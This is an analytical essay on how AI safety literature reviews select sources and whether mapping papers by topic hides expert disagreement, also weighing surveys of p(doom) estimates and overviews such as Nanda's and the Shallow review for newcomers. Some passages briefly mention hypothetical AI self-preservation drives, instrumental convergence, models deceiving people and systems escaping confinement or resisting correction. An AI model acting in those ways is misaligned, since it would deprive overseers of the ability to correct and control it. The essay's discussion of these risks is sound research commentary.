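Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want people to see AI safety as a continuation of older work on aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) started from engineering in their review, *The AI Safety Paradox*, yet their findings differed from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's. They wrote it for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports research on engineering safety, to help it study how industries such as energy and transport can adopt AI safely.

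The researchers analysed 333 sources, including academic papers, news reports, think tank publications, newsletters and social media posts. They limited the search to 20 days, most of them in November 2025, and concentrated on India, the EU, China, the US, Kenya and the UK. A different researcher was responsible for each of the review's three themes, which were critical infrastructure, worker safety and the environment.

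The findings of Coldicutt and colleagues are largely about people and places that the other reviews hardly mention. Workers who label data and moderate content often do so in conditions that violate international labour standards. Mining for the minerals in AI hardware destroys habitats. Companies that buy AI systems often can't find out where the training data came from, so they can't assess the risks properly. Coldicutt and colleagues also describe cases where a measurable gain in safety comes with a new harm to someone else. For example, a camera system may protect workers at a dangerous site while depending on badly paid workers elsewhere to label its training images.

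Few of these sources could have qualified for *AI Safety for Everyone*. A report on mining is unlikely to be motivated by a need for safe algorithms. Even the work on infrastructure, which is closest to traditional safety engineering, would often have failed the rule against papers on a single application, for which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of safe AI for electrical grids. The two reviews both appeal to engineering, but they differ on whether to include a study of a power grid.

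The themes of the Lloyd's Register Foundation review were set before the search, so it can't show that workers and the environment are central to AI safety, just as McLean and colleagues couldn't show that superintelligence is. The review also gives no search terms and says only that the team used a range of methods, so nobody could repeat it. Coldicutt and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that people disagree about whether "safety" refers to present harms or future existential risks. In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt writes that the team used the literature review to arrive at its own definition of safe adoption.

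### One coding scheme for several collections

To find out how much the choice of sources matters, someone would need to apply the same categories to works from different sources and compare the results. Part of this would now be fairly easy, because one of the two reviewers recoded all 1,780 safety papers, including the original 383, under the 2026 scheme, and the coded data is public. Anyone could compare the original papers with the added ones, using only papers that appeared before November 2023 so that the dates match.

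If noise and outliers were still most common among the 383 papers while misspecification was most common among the laboratory papers of the same period, the choice of sources would explain much of the change. If misspecification was most common in both groups, the new categories or the new way of coding would be the more likely cause. If the change appeared only after 2023, that would suggest that the research itself had changed.

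Adding sources that neither review covered is harder. A team could take perhaps 300 works each from journals, conferences, laboratories, the Alignment Forum and engineering reports, and have two people code each work independently. The coders would have to read the full text, since many posts have no abstract, and the categories would need to cover topics such as labour conditions and theories of agency. The coders should also record what problem a work addresses separately from whether its author mentions extinction, because the smallest group in the 2025 review combines the two.

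The team shouldn't then combine the counts from different sources. A forum post may be a few paragraphs and a paper may represent a year's work, so a combined count depends on how many of each there are. In Kirchner and colleagues' collection, posts outnumber papers by three to one, so a pooled ranking would mostly describe the forum. A separate ranking for each source would avoid this. If the rankings were similar, later reviewers could search whichever source was most convenient. The rankings would probably differ, though, because there is much more theory on the forum than in the journals. In that case, reviewers should say which part of the field they have mapped.

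## Whether sorting papers by topic hides disagreement

A review that covered journals, laboratories and forums equally well could still mislead readers if it recorded only each work's topic. How much this matters depends on how much people in AI safety disagree, and about what.

### The main disagreements

People disagree most visibly about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to one wording was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures than the rest. It also reports the answers to a similar question from the audience of an event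 at Harvard. Their median fell between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend such events.

Well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI run from about zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it at 10% to 20%. Such estimates are hard to compare because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* explains, many experts don't give a time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of human power or some other catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

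Researchers can look almost unconcerned about existential risk when they are asked a different question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The final sample was 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. AI Impacts, the organisation behind that survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question got similar answers. This answers a complaint about wording, but researchers might still have no good basis for a forecast.

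The two results are compatible because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. The 3% also leaves out answers that O'Donovan and colleagues put in a separate category for alignment and control, which made up another 4%.

In a more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For 18 of the 24, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies take no new measures. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these aren't estimates of extinction. The experts also disagreed about which risks were most worrying. When each chose three top concerns, the most popular choice,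 weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

Researchers also disagree about whether today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that findings differ on whether alignment gets easier or harder with scale, and proposes measuring each risk separately. It defines the burden B of a risk as the effort a method needs to hold that risk at a fixed safety target on a model of capability N, and assumes B = aN^α. If capability rises a hundredfold, the burden rises tenfold when α is 0.5, a hundredfold when α is 1, and a thousandfold when α is 1.5. The exponent could be low for jailbreaks and high for deception, in which case an optimist and a pessimist might each be right about a different risk. The paper makes no claim about the exponents for today's AI assistants.

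People also disagree about whether present harms should come before possible future ones. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller describe a complaint from each side in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Critics of work on existential risk say it draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Critics of AI ethics say its calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on.

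Finally, experts disagree about how fast to go. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on when people should build AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

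### Why experts disagree

Field's survey is the most useful of these for explaining the split because it covered the beliefs behind people's estimates. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average rating.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
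| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

All three groups tend to agree with the last statement, but they differ sharply on the first two. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both. A review that recorded only that researchers take catastrophic risk seriously would leave out this overlap.

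Answers to several statements were correlated. Field describes one outlook in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls these two polarised camps, which seems too strong, because answers can be correlated even if most people are somewhere in the middle. The averages for safety researchers also come from about ten people at most.

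Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments more often than they reject them. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

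An experiment within the survey also gives some reason for doubt. Respondents read either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project hardly converged after eight weeks of argument. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the disagreement, and different assumptions about what AI is probably explain more.

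Even people who follow the field closely find it hard to tell who believes what. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) write in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* that people they talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. A good map of the literature should help with this.

### Four works in one cell

Work from 2025 shows what a topic map can leave out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Roytburg and Miller summarise Yudkowsky as holding that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable.

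Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they compare AI to electricity or the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades, with existing institutions keeping people in control. Stephens, in a blog post also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes an outline in which they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

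*The Alignment Trap* (2025) offers a proof that real-world safety rules contain more information than any feasible neural network can store. It concludes that people must either limit what AI systems can do, so that they can still check the systems' safety, or accept some risk they can't remove.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different safety methods fail in the same situations. Three methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in a thousand times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincide. The paper argues that current methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, share many weaknesses. It presents some costlier alternatives as more promising but argues that companies in a race are unlikely to pay for them.

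A reviewer who charted these works by topic might produce this table.

| Work | Type | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Book | Catastrophic risk from advanced AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Essay | Catastrophic risk from advanced AI |
| *The Alignment Trap* | Theoretical paper | Catastrophic risk from advanced AI |
| *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* | Comparison of methods | Catastrophic risk from advanced AI |

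The finished map would show these four works as a single cell containing the number 4. A chart that sorts them by claim looks very different.

| Work | Claim | Main ground | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superhuman AI would kill everyone | Nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods | Current methods keep working as systems become far more capable than people |
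| Narayanan and Kapoor | People can stay in control of AI with existing institutions | AI's effects spread slowly, over decades | AI transforms the economy within a few years, or escapes control despite those institutions |
| *The Alignment Trap* | Nobody can fully guarantee that highly capable AI is safe | Safety rules contain too much information for a network to store | An error in the proof, or evidence that a system can be safe without storing every rule |
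| *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* | Relying on current methods alone is very risky | The methods tend to fail in the same situations | Tests show that they fail in different situations |

The works in the claims chart differ in more than the probability they assign to the same event. Yudkowsky and Soares make a prediction about superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the usual idea of it makes sense. *The Alignment Trap* shares some of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about control but allows that AI of limited ability could be safe. A reader could accept the argument about shared weaknesses without taking a side on superintelligence.

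These differences affect policy. Aalborg University points out that Denmark could mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but might need new institutions if it isn't. A Danish official who saw only the topic map would learn that four works discuss catastrophe, but that wouldn't help them choose between adapting rules and creating institutions.

The claims chart is harder to get right, however. The entries in its last column are inferences from each argument, and the writers might reject them. Evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would also be dangerous to collect, because testing it directly would require building the system they warn about. A reviewer would have to look for earlier signs, such as whether the burden of keeping models safe grows more slowly than the models' capability.

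In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own worldview as almost tautological, and add that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. No single observation refutes a view like that, so the reviewer has to find narrower claims inside it. One candidate is the big gap between models and products that Narayanan describes in a slide presentation in *AI as Normal Technology*, because researchers can measure how long it lasts. The presentation treats the invention of AI methods as separate from the making of products and their adoption.

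A reviewer could easily mistake the basis for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology". Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, so a reviewer might conclude that the argument depends on models improving slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who came to agree with them for that reason may not have understood the argument. A legal commentator in Jotwell predicts that people will misread the label "normal technology", and notes that the argument is not a reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

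One reply to the essay, oliviahelens's 2026 post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. A topic map would raise the number in the cell from 4 to 5 without showing that the two disagree.

### Two cells with 40 papers each

The same problem occurs on a larger scale. A topic map might show 40 papers on whether a model can hide its aims during testing and 40 on whether people can reliably switch off an advanced system. If all the papers on hidden aims concluded that a model can hide them, and the papers on switching off split 20 to 20, the map would still show 40 for each question, and a reader couldn't tell which one was in dispute.

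A simple way to measure the difference is to calculate the share of pairs of papers in a cell that disagree. Among the papers on hidden aims, no pairs disagree. The 40 papers on switching off form 780 pairs, of which 20 × 20 = 400, or 51%, disagree. A reviewer could print this percentage, or just the numbers of papers for and against, next to the total.

A reader couldn't tell from either figure who is right. The 40 papers that agree might all share one flaw, like the ten monitoring papers in the earlier example, and the 20 papers on one side might be much better than the 20 on the other. Some of the disagreement could also disappear on a closer reading, if half the researchers meant a chatbot and the rest meant a system that can copy itself to other computers. But a reader who knows about the split will know to look for these explanations.

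Averages can hide disagreement too. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% on average. The average would be the same whether everyone said 21.5% or a quarter said 80% and the rest said 2%. The data are public, so readers can check how far apart the experts were.

### Topics that safety and ethics share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 comparison of AI safety and AI ethics is the best test of whether shared topics go with shared views. They compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The single coder, who again saw only titles and abstracts, labelled every paper twice, once with the categories of its own field and once with the categories of both. They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, but also describe how each field approaches them.

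| Shared topic | What AI ethics papers tend to ask | What AI safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can people understand a decision and act on the explanation? | Can developers understand, monitor and control a model? |
| Poorly specified systems | Where does communication between people and AI break down? | Do developers know what the system can do and should do? |
| Benchmarks | Do they measure fairness? | Do they measure robustness, misuse and uncontrolled abilities? |
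| Governance | Who is liable and accountable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Data transparency | Where did the data come from, and was its use legal? | What has the model memorised, and how well does it generalise? |
| Changes in data | Does the system stay fair? | Does it still perform well? |
| Malicious use | Will it obey unethical commands or give in to jailbreaks? | Can someone jailbreak it or poison its training data? |

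Researchers in the two fields ask the most similar questions when they study malicious use. On most other topics, their questions differ. They can ask different questions without disagreeing, since an engineer could accept every finding about fairness and still study performance. But because the questions differ, a high count of papers in a shared category is poor evidence of shared views.

Papers on the same topic can also directly conflict. One paper on governance might recommend that companies publish their models so that outsiders can check them for bias, while another might recommend that companies keep them private so that nobody can remove the safeguards. A company can't do both, but a review that sorts papers by topic would count both as contributions to the same concern.

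Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that their study doesn't address the two fields' disagreements about the nature of AI, political philosophy or moral outlook. Studying those would take extensive sociological and anthropological research. They also set aside cases where the fields' aims might be incompatible. Their results therefore show where people in the two fields could work together, but not how much they agree.

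Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of dealing with the tensions and prefer the last. In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they avoid the subject, often in the name of neutrality. In compartmentalised coexistence, both sides attend the same conferences but speak on separate panels and don't question each other's assumptions. In critical bridging, people set out where they disagree and still look for problems they can work on together.

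A review sorted by topic resembles compartmentalised coexistence, because it lists each group's work separately and no group has to contradict another. Critical bridging also requires a record of the groups' disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for a formal taxonomy of these disagreements to show where bridging has to stop and negotiation has to begin.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's other evidence of overlap is that abstracts in AI safety and AI ethics are becoming more alike. They used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar content producing similar lists, and compared the lists year by year. The similarity has grown mostly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. The researchers warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change by making everyone's prose more uniform. Running the same comparison on two unrelated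 subjects, such as astronomy and nursing, would help test this. If those subjects' abstracts had converged just as much, writing tools would be the more likely cause.

Even if the texts really have become more similar, that wouldn't show that people agree more. "Current methods will control superintelligence" and "current methods will not control superintelligence" differ by one word, and software of this kind would probably score them as very similar. Safety papers may also have moved closer to ethics papers only because researchers in both fields now write about the same chatbots.

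### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller study the divide between safety and ethics by focusing on who writes papers together instead of on topics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both fields, and 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category. A chain of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

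Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence that contact between the two fields depends on a small elite. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields, but the figure was still 53% with randomly assigned labels, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. About half of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their records, which suggests that the boundary is less clear than the 83.1% implies.

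Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the divide persists despite a large overlap in themes. This inference is doubtful, because fields can share themes and still disagree deeply. Their own account of the two complaints about priorities describes an intellectual dispute, which they suggest underlies the separation.

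Co-authorship doesn't measure opinion either, since two people who never write together may hold the same views, and colleagues at one laboratory may disagree about whether their work will end in disaster. Any comparison of two whole fields also leaves out the disagreements within each. For example, Yudkowsky and the people who design the safety methods he distrusts would all count as safety researchers.

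### The precedent of AI ethics guidelines

Reviewers of AI ethics guidelines encountered this problem earlier. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found that guidelines from many countries were converging on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed on what those principles meant and how to put them into practice. Brent Mittelstadt argued in the same year that agreement on high-level principles can hide deeper political and moral conflict.

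For example, a company and a trade union can both endorse fairness even if the company means equal error rates in its hiring software and the union means that software shouldn't make hiring decisions. A tally of guidelines that mention fairness would count them as agreeing. Jobin and her co-authors could report the divergence because their survey also compared how the documents interpreted each principle. Their study therefore supports both sides of the argument about maps, since it revealed a disagreement that counting topics had hidden.

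### Adding positions to a map

Defenders of scoping reviews can reasonably blame the form used to record data rather than the method. Nothing in the PRISMA-ScR checklist prevents reviewers from recording each author's position, and the founders of the method suggested sorting studies by theory. The form would need an entry for "none stated", because many technical papers test a method without taking a position on any broader question.

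Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how vulnerable different groups, such as users and developers, are to each risk. Their chart shows both agreement and disagreement by putting a rating in bold where at least 90% of the experts came within one point of the median. The experts agreed this closely on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones, so a reader can see that a rating in the middle of the scale often reflects a lack of agreement. The risk categories came from the MIT repository, so in this case a topic map supplied the categories for recording the experts' judgements.

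Recording positions takes more work than recording topics. O'Donovan and colleagues tried using software to sort 3,718 written answers about researchers' worries, found it unhelpful and sorted them by hand. Those were direct answers to a single question, but in a long paper a position may appear only in the last section or come with conditions, so reviewers would have to read whole papers.

A study of this kind could also measure how much disagreement a topic map hides. Researchers could take 50 papers from each of the seven topics that safety and ethics share and record each paper's position on a few disputed claims, such as whether current methods will work on much more capable systems. They could then calculate how often two papers on the same topic disagree when both take a position, as in the example with 40 papers, and compare that rate with the rate for pairs drawn from the whole sample.

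Sorting by topic would hide little disagreement if papers on the same topic rarely disagreed. If they disagreed as often as papers picked at random, knowing a paper's topic would not help readers predict its author's views. The team might also find that most of the papers take no position on any of the claims. The disagreements would then be mainly in books, essays and forum posts, which reviewers would have to include to map them.

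## Whether broad surveys help newcomers

AI safety has too many papers for a beginner to read. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built with the help of an AI model. Reading them all at an hour each would take about two years of full-time work. Newcomers therefore have to rely on someone else's selection, and what they need from it depends on what they plan to do.

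Three kinds of newcomer make good test cases: a student choosing a thesis problem, a machine learning researcher moving from another subject, and an official who has to advise a minister.

| | Student | Machine learning researcher | Official | Does a typical scoping review supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Most of it, from the beginning | Safety terms, and familiar words with a new meaning | Terms that appear in laws and company reports | Usually |
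| Who works on what | Possible supervisors | Teams that could use their skills | People to consult | Partly: papers and topics, but rarely current teams |
| What is contested | Assumptions a thesis would depend on | Reasons for thinking a problem matters | Disputes that would change the decision | Only if the reviewers record positions |
| What is good | Work to build on | Methods and results to trust | Findings strong enough to act on | Only if the reviewers appraise |

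Scoping reviews help most with vocabulary. A machine learning researcher who knows only one meaning of "privacy", for example, could learn from Slattery and colleagues that others use it differently. A student who wants to know who works on what can find hundreds of authors' names in a scoping review, but can't learn from it which of them still work on the subject or take students.

Officials need scoping reviews less, because others already write overviews for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) opens with a four-page summary of research priorities, arranged by policy area. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe that report as a comprehensive review of the latest research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI.

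### Nanda's overview and a reader's complaint

Students and researchers who want to work on alignment can choose from several overviews, and the best known aren't scoping reviews. Neel Nanda wrote *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* in 2021. In a longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Nanda explains that it followed several months of confusion while trying to get into the field. The draft took about 20 hours, and some 20 people commented on it.

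Nanda sorted research into five types by motivation instead of by topic. Some researchers try to prevent a particular catastrophe, and some make plans for building safe advanced AI. Others do work that should be useful whatever happens, clarify confused concepts, or bring more people into the field. This grouping helps a beginner understand why one person writes about decision theory while another trains language models to summarise text.

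Nanda described three "agendas" of the second type, plans for building safe AI. In one, a person works with many copies of a weak AI system, researchers train a new system to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. In another, two AI systems debate in front of a judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. In the third, AI systems start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave.

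Nanda called these the three most prominent agendas. A reader objected that a bird's-eye view of the field should have included corrigibility, and pointed out that Nanda had given a different reason for the choice in the longer document, where they were the three that Nanda knew best, had seen the most work on and thought most worth learning. Nanda agreed and changed the introduction to explain this. The reader had written papers on corrigibility and so had an interest in the matter, but the complaint was fair, because a beginner can't tell a personal selection from a complete overview unless the writer explains how it was made.

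Another reader found the overview very helpful, having read several books on AI risk without being able to tell these strands of research apart. The reader also asked whether others disagreed with Nanda's categories. Beginners need to know this and can't learn it from the categories themselves.

A scoping review should avoid the original mistake, because the reviewers have to publish their search terms and criteria. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't search for "corrigibility" either. An expert could see this from their list of search terms, but a beginner who had never heard of corrigibility wouldn't notice the omission. For beginners, a plain warning at the top may be more useful than a full search strategy. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, opens with a warning that it is probably biased towards the areas the author knows best.

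Nanda's draft now carries the label "extremely out of date", and it is mainly of historical interest.

### An overview with opinions

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) because they thought no existing source explained this well. They spent about 75 hours on it. A table lists 24 organisations, people and projects, with the problem each works on, its approach and its size. For most entries, the text also describes the work in more detail, explains the motivation for it and gives at least one author's opinion of it.

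Scoping reviewers normally leave such opinions out, but these opinions can teach a beginner a lot. Larsen doubted that Anthropic's work on interpretability would scale to much more advanced AI, because larger models seemed harder to interpret. Larsen added that an example of models becoming easier to interpret as they grew would be a reason to reconsider. A student could learn from this what the dispute was about and what evidence to look for. The two authors also sometimes disagreed in print. Larsen put one version of the risk of a future with enormous suffering below 1%, while Lifland put it closer to 5%.

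A beginner could also give these opinions too much weight. Larsen and Lifland warned that many of their opinions could easily change, and that they knew little about academic alignment research and had included only a few academics. Like Nanda, Larsen was still learning the field, and wrote most of the post during a training programme for alignment researchers. That probably made it easier to see what needed explaining, but harder to judge which work was good.

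Academics also wrote the survey *AI Alignment* as a starting point for AI researchers who are new to the subject. It has four categories: learning from feedback, learning when conditions change, checking that a system is safe, and governance. Its authors worked mainly from academic sources and asked forum readers to point out omissions.

### The Shallow review

A series of annual lists is probably the closest thing to a scoping review that newcomers to alignment have used. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, appeared in November 2023. It criticizes existing maps as mostly too old to guide anyone. It describes itself as "mostly just a big index" and acknowledges that even a list of links is subjective.

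The latest edition seems to be Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It covers about 70 research agendas and has about 800 links, up from roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team searched for papers and forum posts, used language models to filter and sort the results, then checked them by hand. They spent about two hours on each entry and say they lack expertise in almost all of them. The review leaves out policy, misuse and technical standards, so an official would find little in it about most decisions governments face.

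The entry on unlearning shows what a reader gets.

| Field | Entry for unlearning |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | Removing dangerous knowledge, or stopping a model from learning it, makes the model safer |
| General approach | Engineering, and study of how models work inside |
| Target case | Pessimistic, meaning that alignment is hard but not as hard as it could be |
| Problems addressed | Three, such as an AI system escaping from confinement |
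| People | 16 names |
| Critiques | One paper, on why existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving, the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, and others |
| Estimated staff | 10 to 50 full-time |
| Outputs | 18 papers and posts |

This entry gives a beginner more than most scoping reviews do. A student could use it to find a supervisor, or an engineer to find an employer. The theory of change and the target case state what has to be true for the work to matter, so they also show part of what people disagree about. The entry on "iterative alignment", the ordinary fine-tuning that most companies do, lists about ten of these assumptions, including that models won't easily learn to deceive people without practice. It also links to eight general critiques.

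Critiques are nevertheless the weakest part of the series. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) has several entries marked "Critiques: not found". A beginner could take this to mean that nobody objects to the work, when it may only mean that nobody has written the objections down. Arb Research says that technical critiques are somewhat rare and that its coverage of them is probably poor. The entry on unlearning lists only one critique, yet its 18 outputs include papers titled *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, which a reader who checked only the critiques line would miss. Readers who do follow a critique still have to work out whether anybody has answered it.

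A commenter from the company AE Studio reported that the 2025 edition's entry on its work listed an invented critique, with a placeholder for a link, and gave three of the company's outputs titles that no real paper or post had. Ten friends of the team had read the draft, and the team had asked 50 researchers to check it. Asked about AI assistance, Arb Research replied that people had written the whole review and that it had described how it used language models. A beginner might spend an afternoon looking for an invented critique that an expert on AE Studio's agenda would spot at once.

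The series doesn't help newcomers much with judging quality either. The 2024 edition says it doesn't comment on quality, and links instead to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work. It also reports a commenter's objection that the review shouldn't be published at all, because its length would fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. It disagrees, but warns readers that "activity is not the same as progress". Beginners are probably the most likely to confuse the two.

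The series' website, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), counts how many agendas might help with each of 13 problems. It counts 29 for AI systems whose goals go wrong in new situations, 6 for systems that resist correction, and zero for the problem that any plan good enough to solve alignment might be too complex for people to check. The site warns that its list of problems reflects "one particular view of the field", so a student who sees the zero as an opportunity may find that people who reject that view don't think the problem needs solving.

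Reader comments have partly made up for these weaknesses. A researcher commented that the 2024 edition had dropped an agenda included the year before, and the authors put it back. Another reader asked for a summary that would fit on one screen. The 2025 edition is still too long to read, as its authors admit. This is a problem for beginners, who don't yet know which agendas to look up, though not for someone looking up a single agenda.

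### What newcomers have found useful

Nobody seems to have tested whether a scoping review helps beginners in AI safety. The available evidence is about other resources or other fields.

In June and July 2022, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, asked people how useful they had found 24 alignment resources. Of the 139 people who gave details about themselves, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career and 30 already had paid technical work in the field. Ninety-nine people rated the resources they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful).

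| Resource | Average among all respondents | Average among people trying to enter the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, a research programme | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A machine learning bootcamp | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The highest-rated resources involve other people, so beginners can ask what a term means or whether everyone accepts a claim, which they can't do with a document. The list included an annual review of the alignment literature, but it wasn't among the top resources in any of the groups Filan reported. Professionals and newcomers largely agreed on what to recommend to beginners, and both groups put the introductory course and Rob Miles's videos near the top.

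These results are only weak evidence against written surveys. People choose whether to attend a camp, and those who get in and finish are probably keener than someone who skims a literature review. Some averages come from very few answers, and people who had tried the field and left were unlikely to respond. Filan asked how useful people found the resources, not what they had learned from them. The respondents were mostly people already interested in alignment, so the results show little about officials.

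Course evaluations have a similar problem. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* lists a June 2024 post about a 2022 alignment course under the title "5→37% working on AI safety". People who sign up for such a course often already want to change career, so the two percentages can't show how many would have changed career without the course. There doesn't seem to be a controlled trial of an introductory AI safety course from 2025 or 2026.

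### How reviews change what people read

There is better evidence on how review articles affect a field. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, studied 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals from 1990 to 2016. The only articles they counted as reviews were those in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarize a subject.

An article with average characteristics received about 11% fewer citations in every year after a review first cited it than it otherwise would have. Among all articles that reviews cited, the median drop was nearly 40% per review. People apparently cited the review instead. About 30% of the articles were predicted to gain citations, but only around an eighth of those were predicted to more than double them.

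McMahan and McFarland also looked at which articles other researchers cited together. Before a review, the articles on a subject typically formed several tight clusters connected by a few articles. Afterwards, more of the citations ran through a few hubs, and other articles were cited together less often. The new hubs tended to be articles that had previously connected the clusters. To check that this wouldn't have happened anyway, McMahan and McFarland compared about 6,500 reviews with similar articles published elsewhere. The differences remained but were small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

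This simplification partly helps beginners, since a review is meant to spare people from reading everything. But beginners also inherit the reviewer's choices. McMahan and McFarland argue that reviews suppress many of a subject's core discussions and conflicts. In a post on the LSE Impact of Social Sciences blog, McMahan adds that reviews shape new subfields according to the reviewers' perspectives and could reinforce existing gender and racial barriers.

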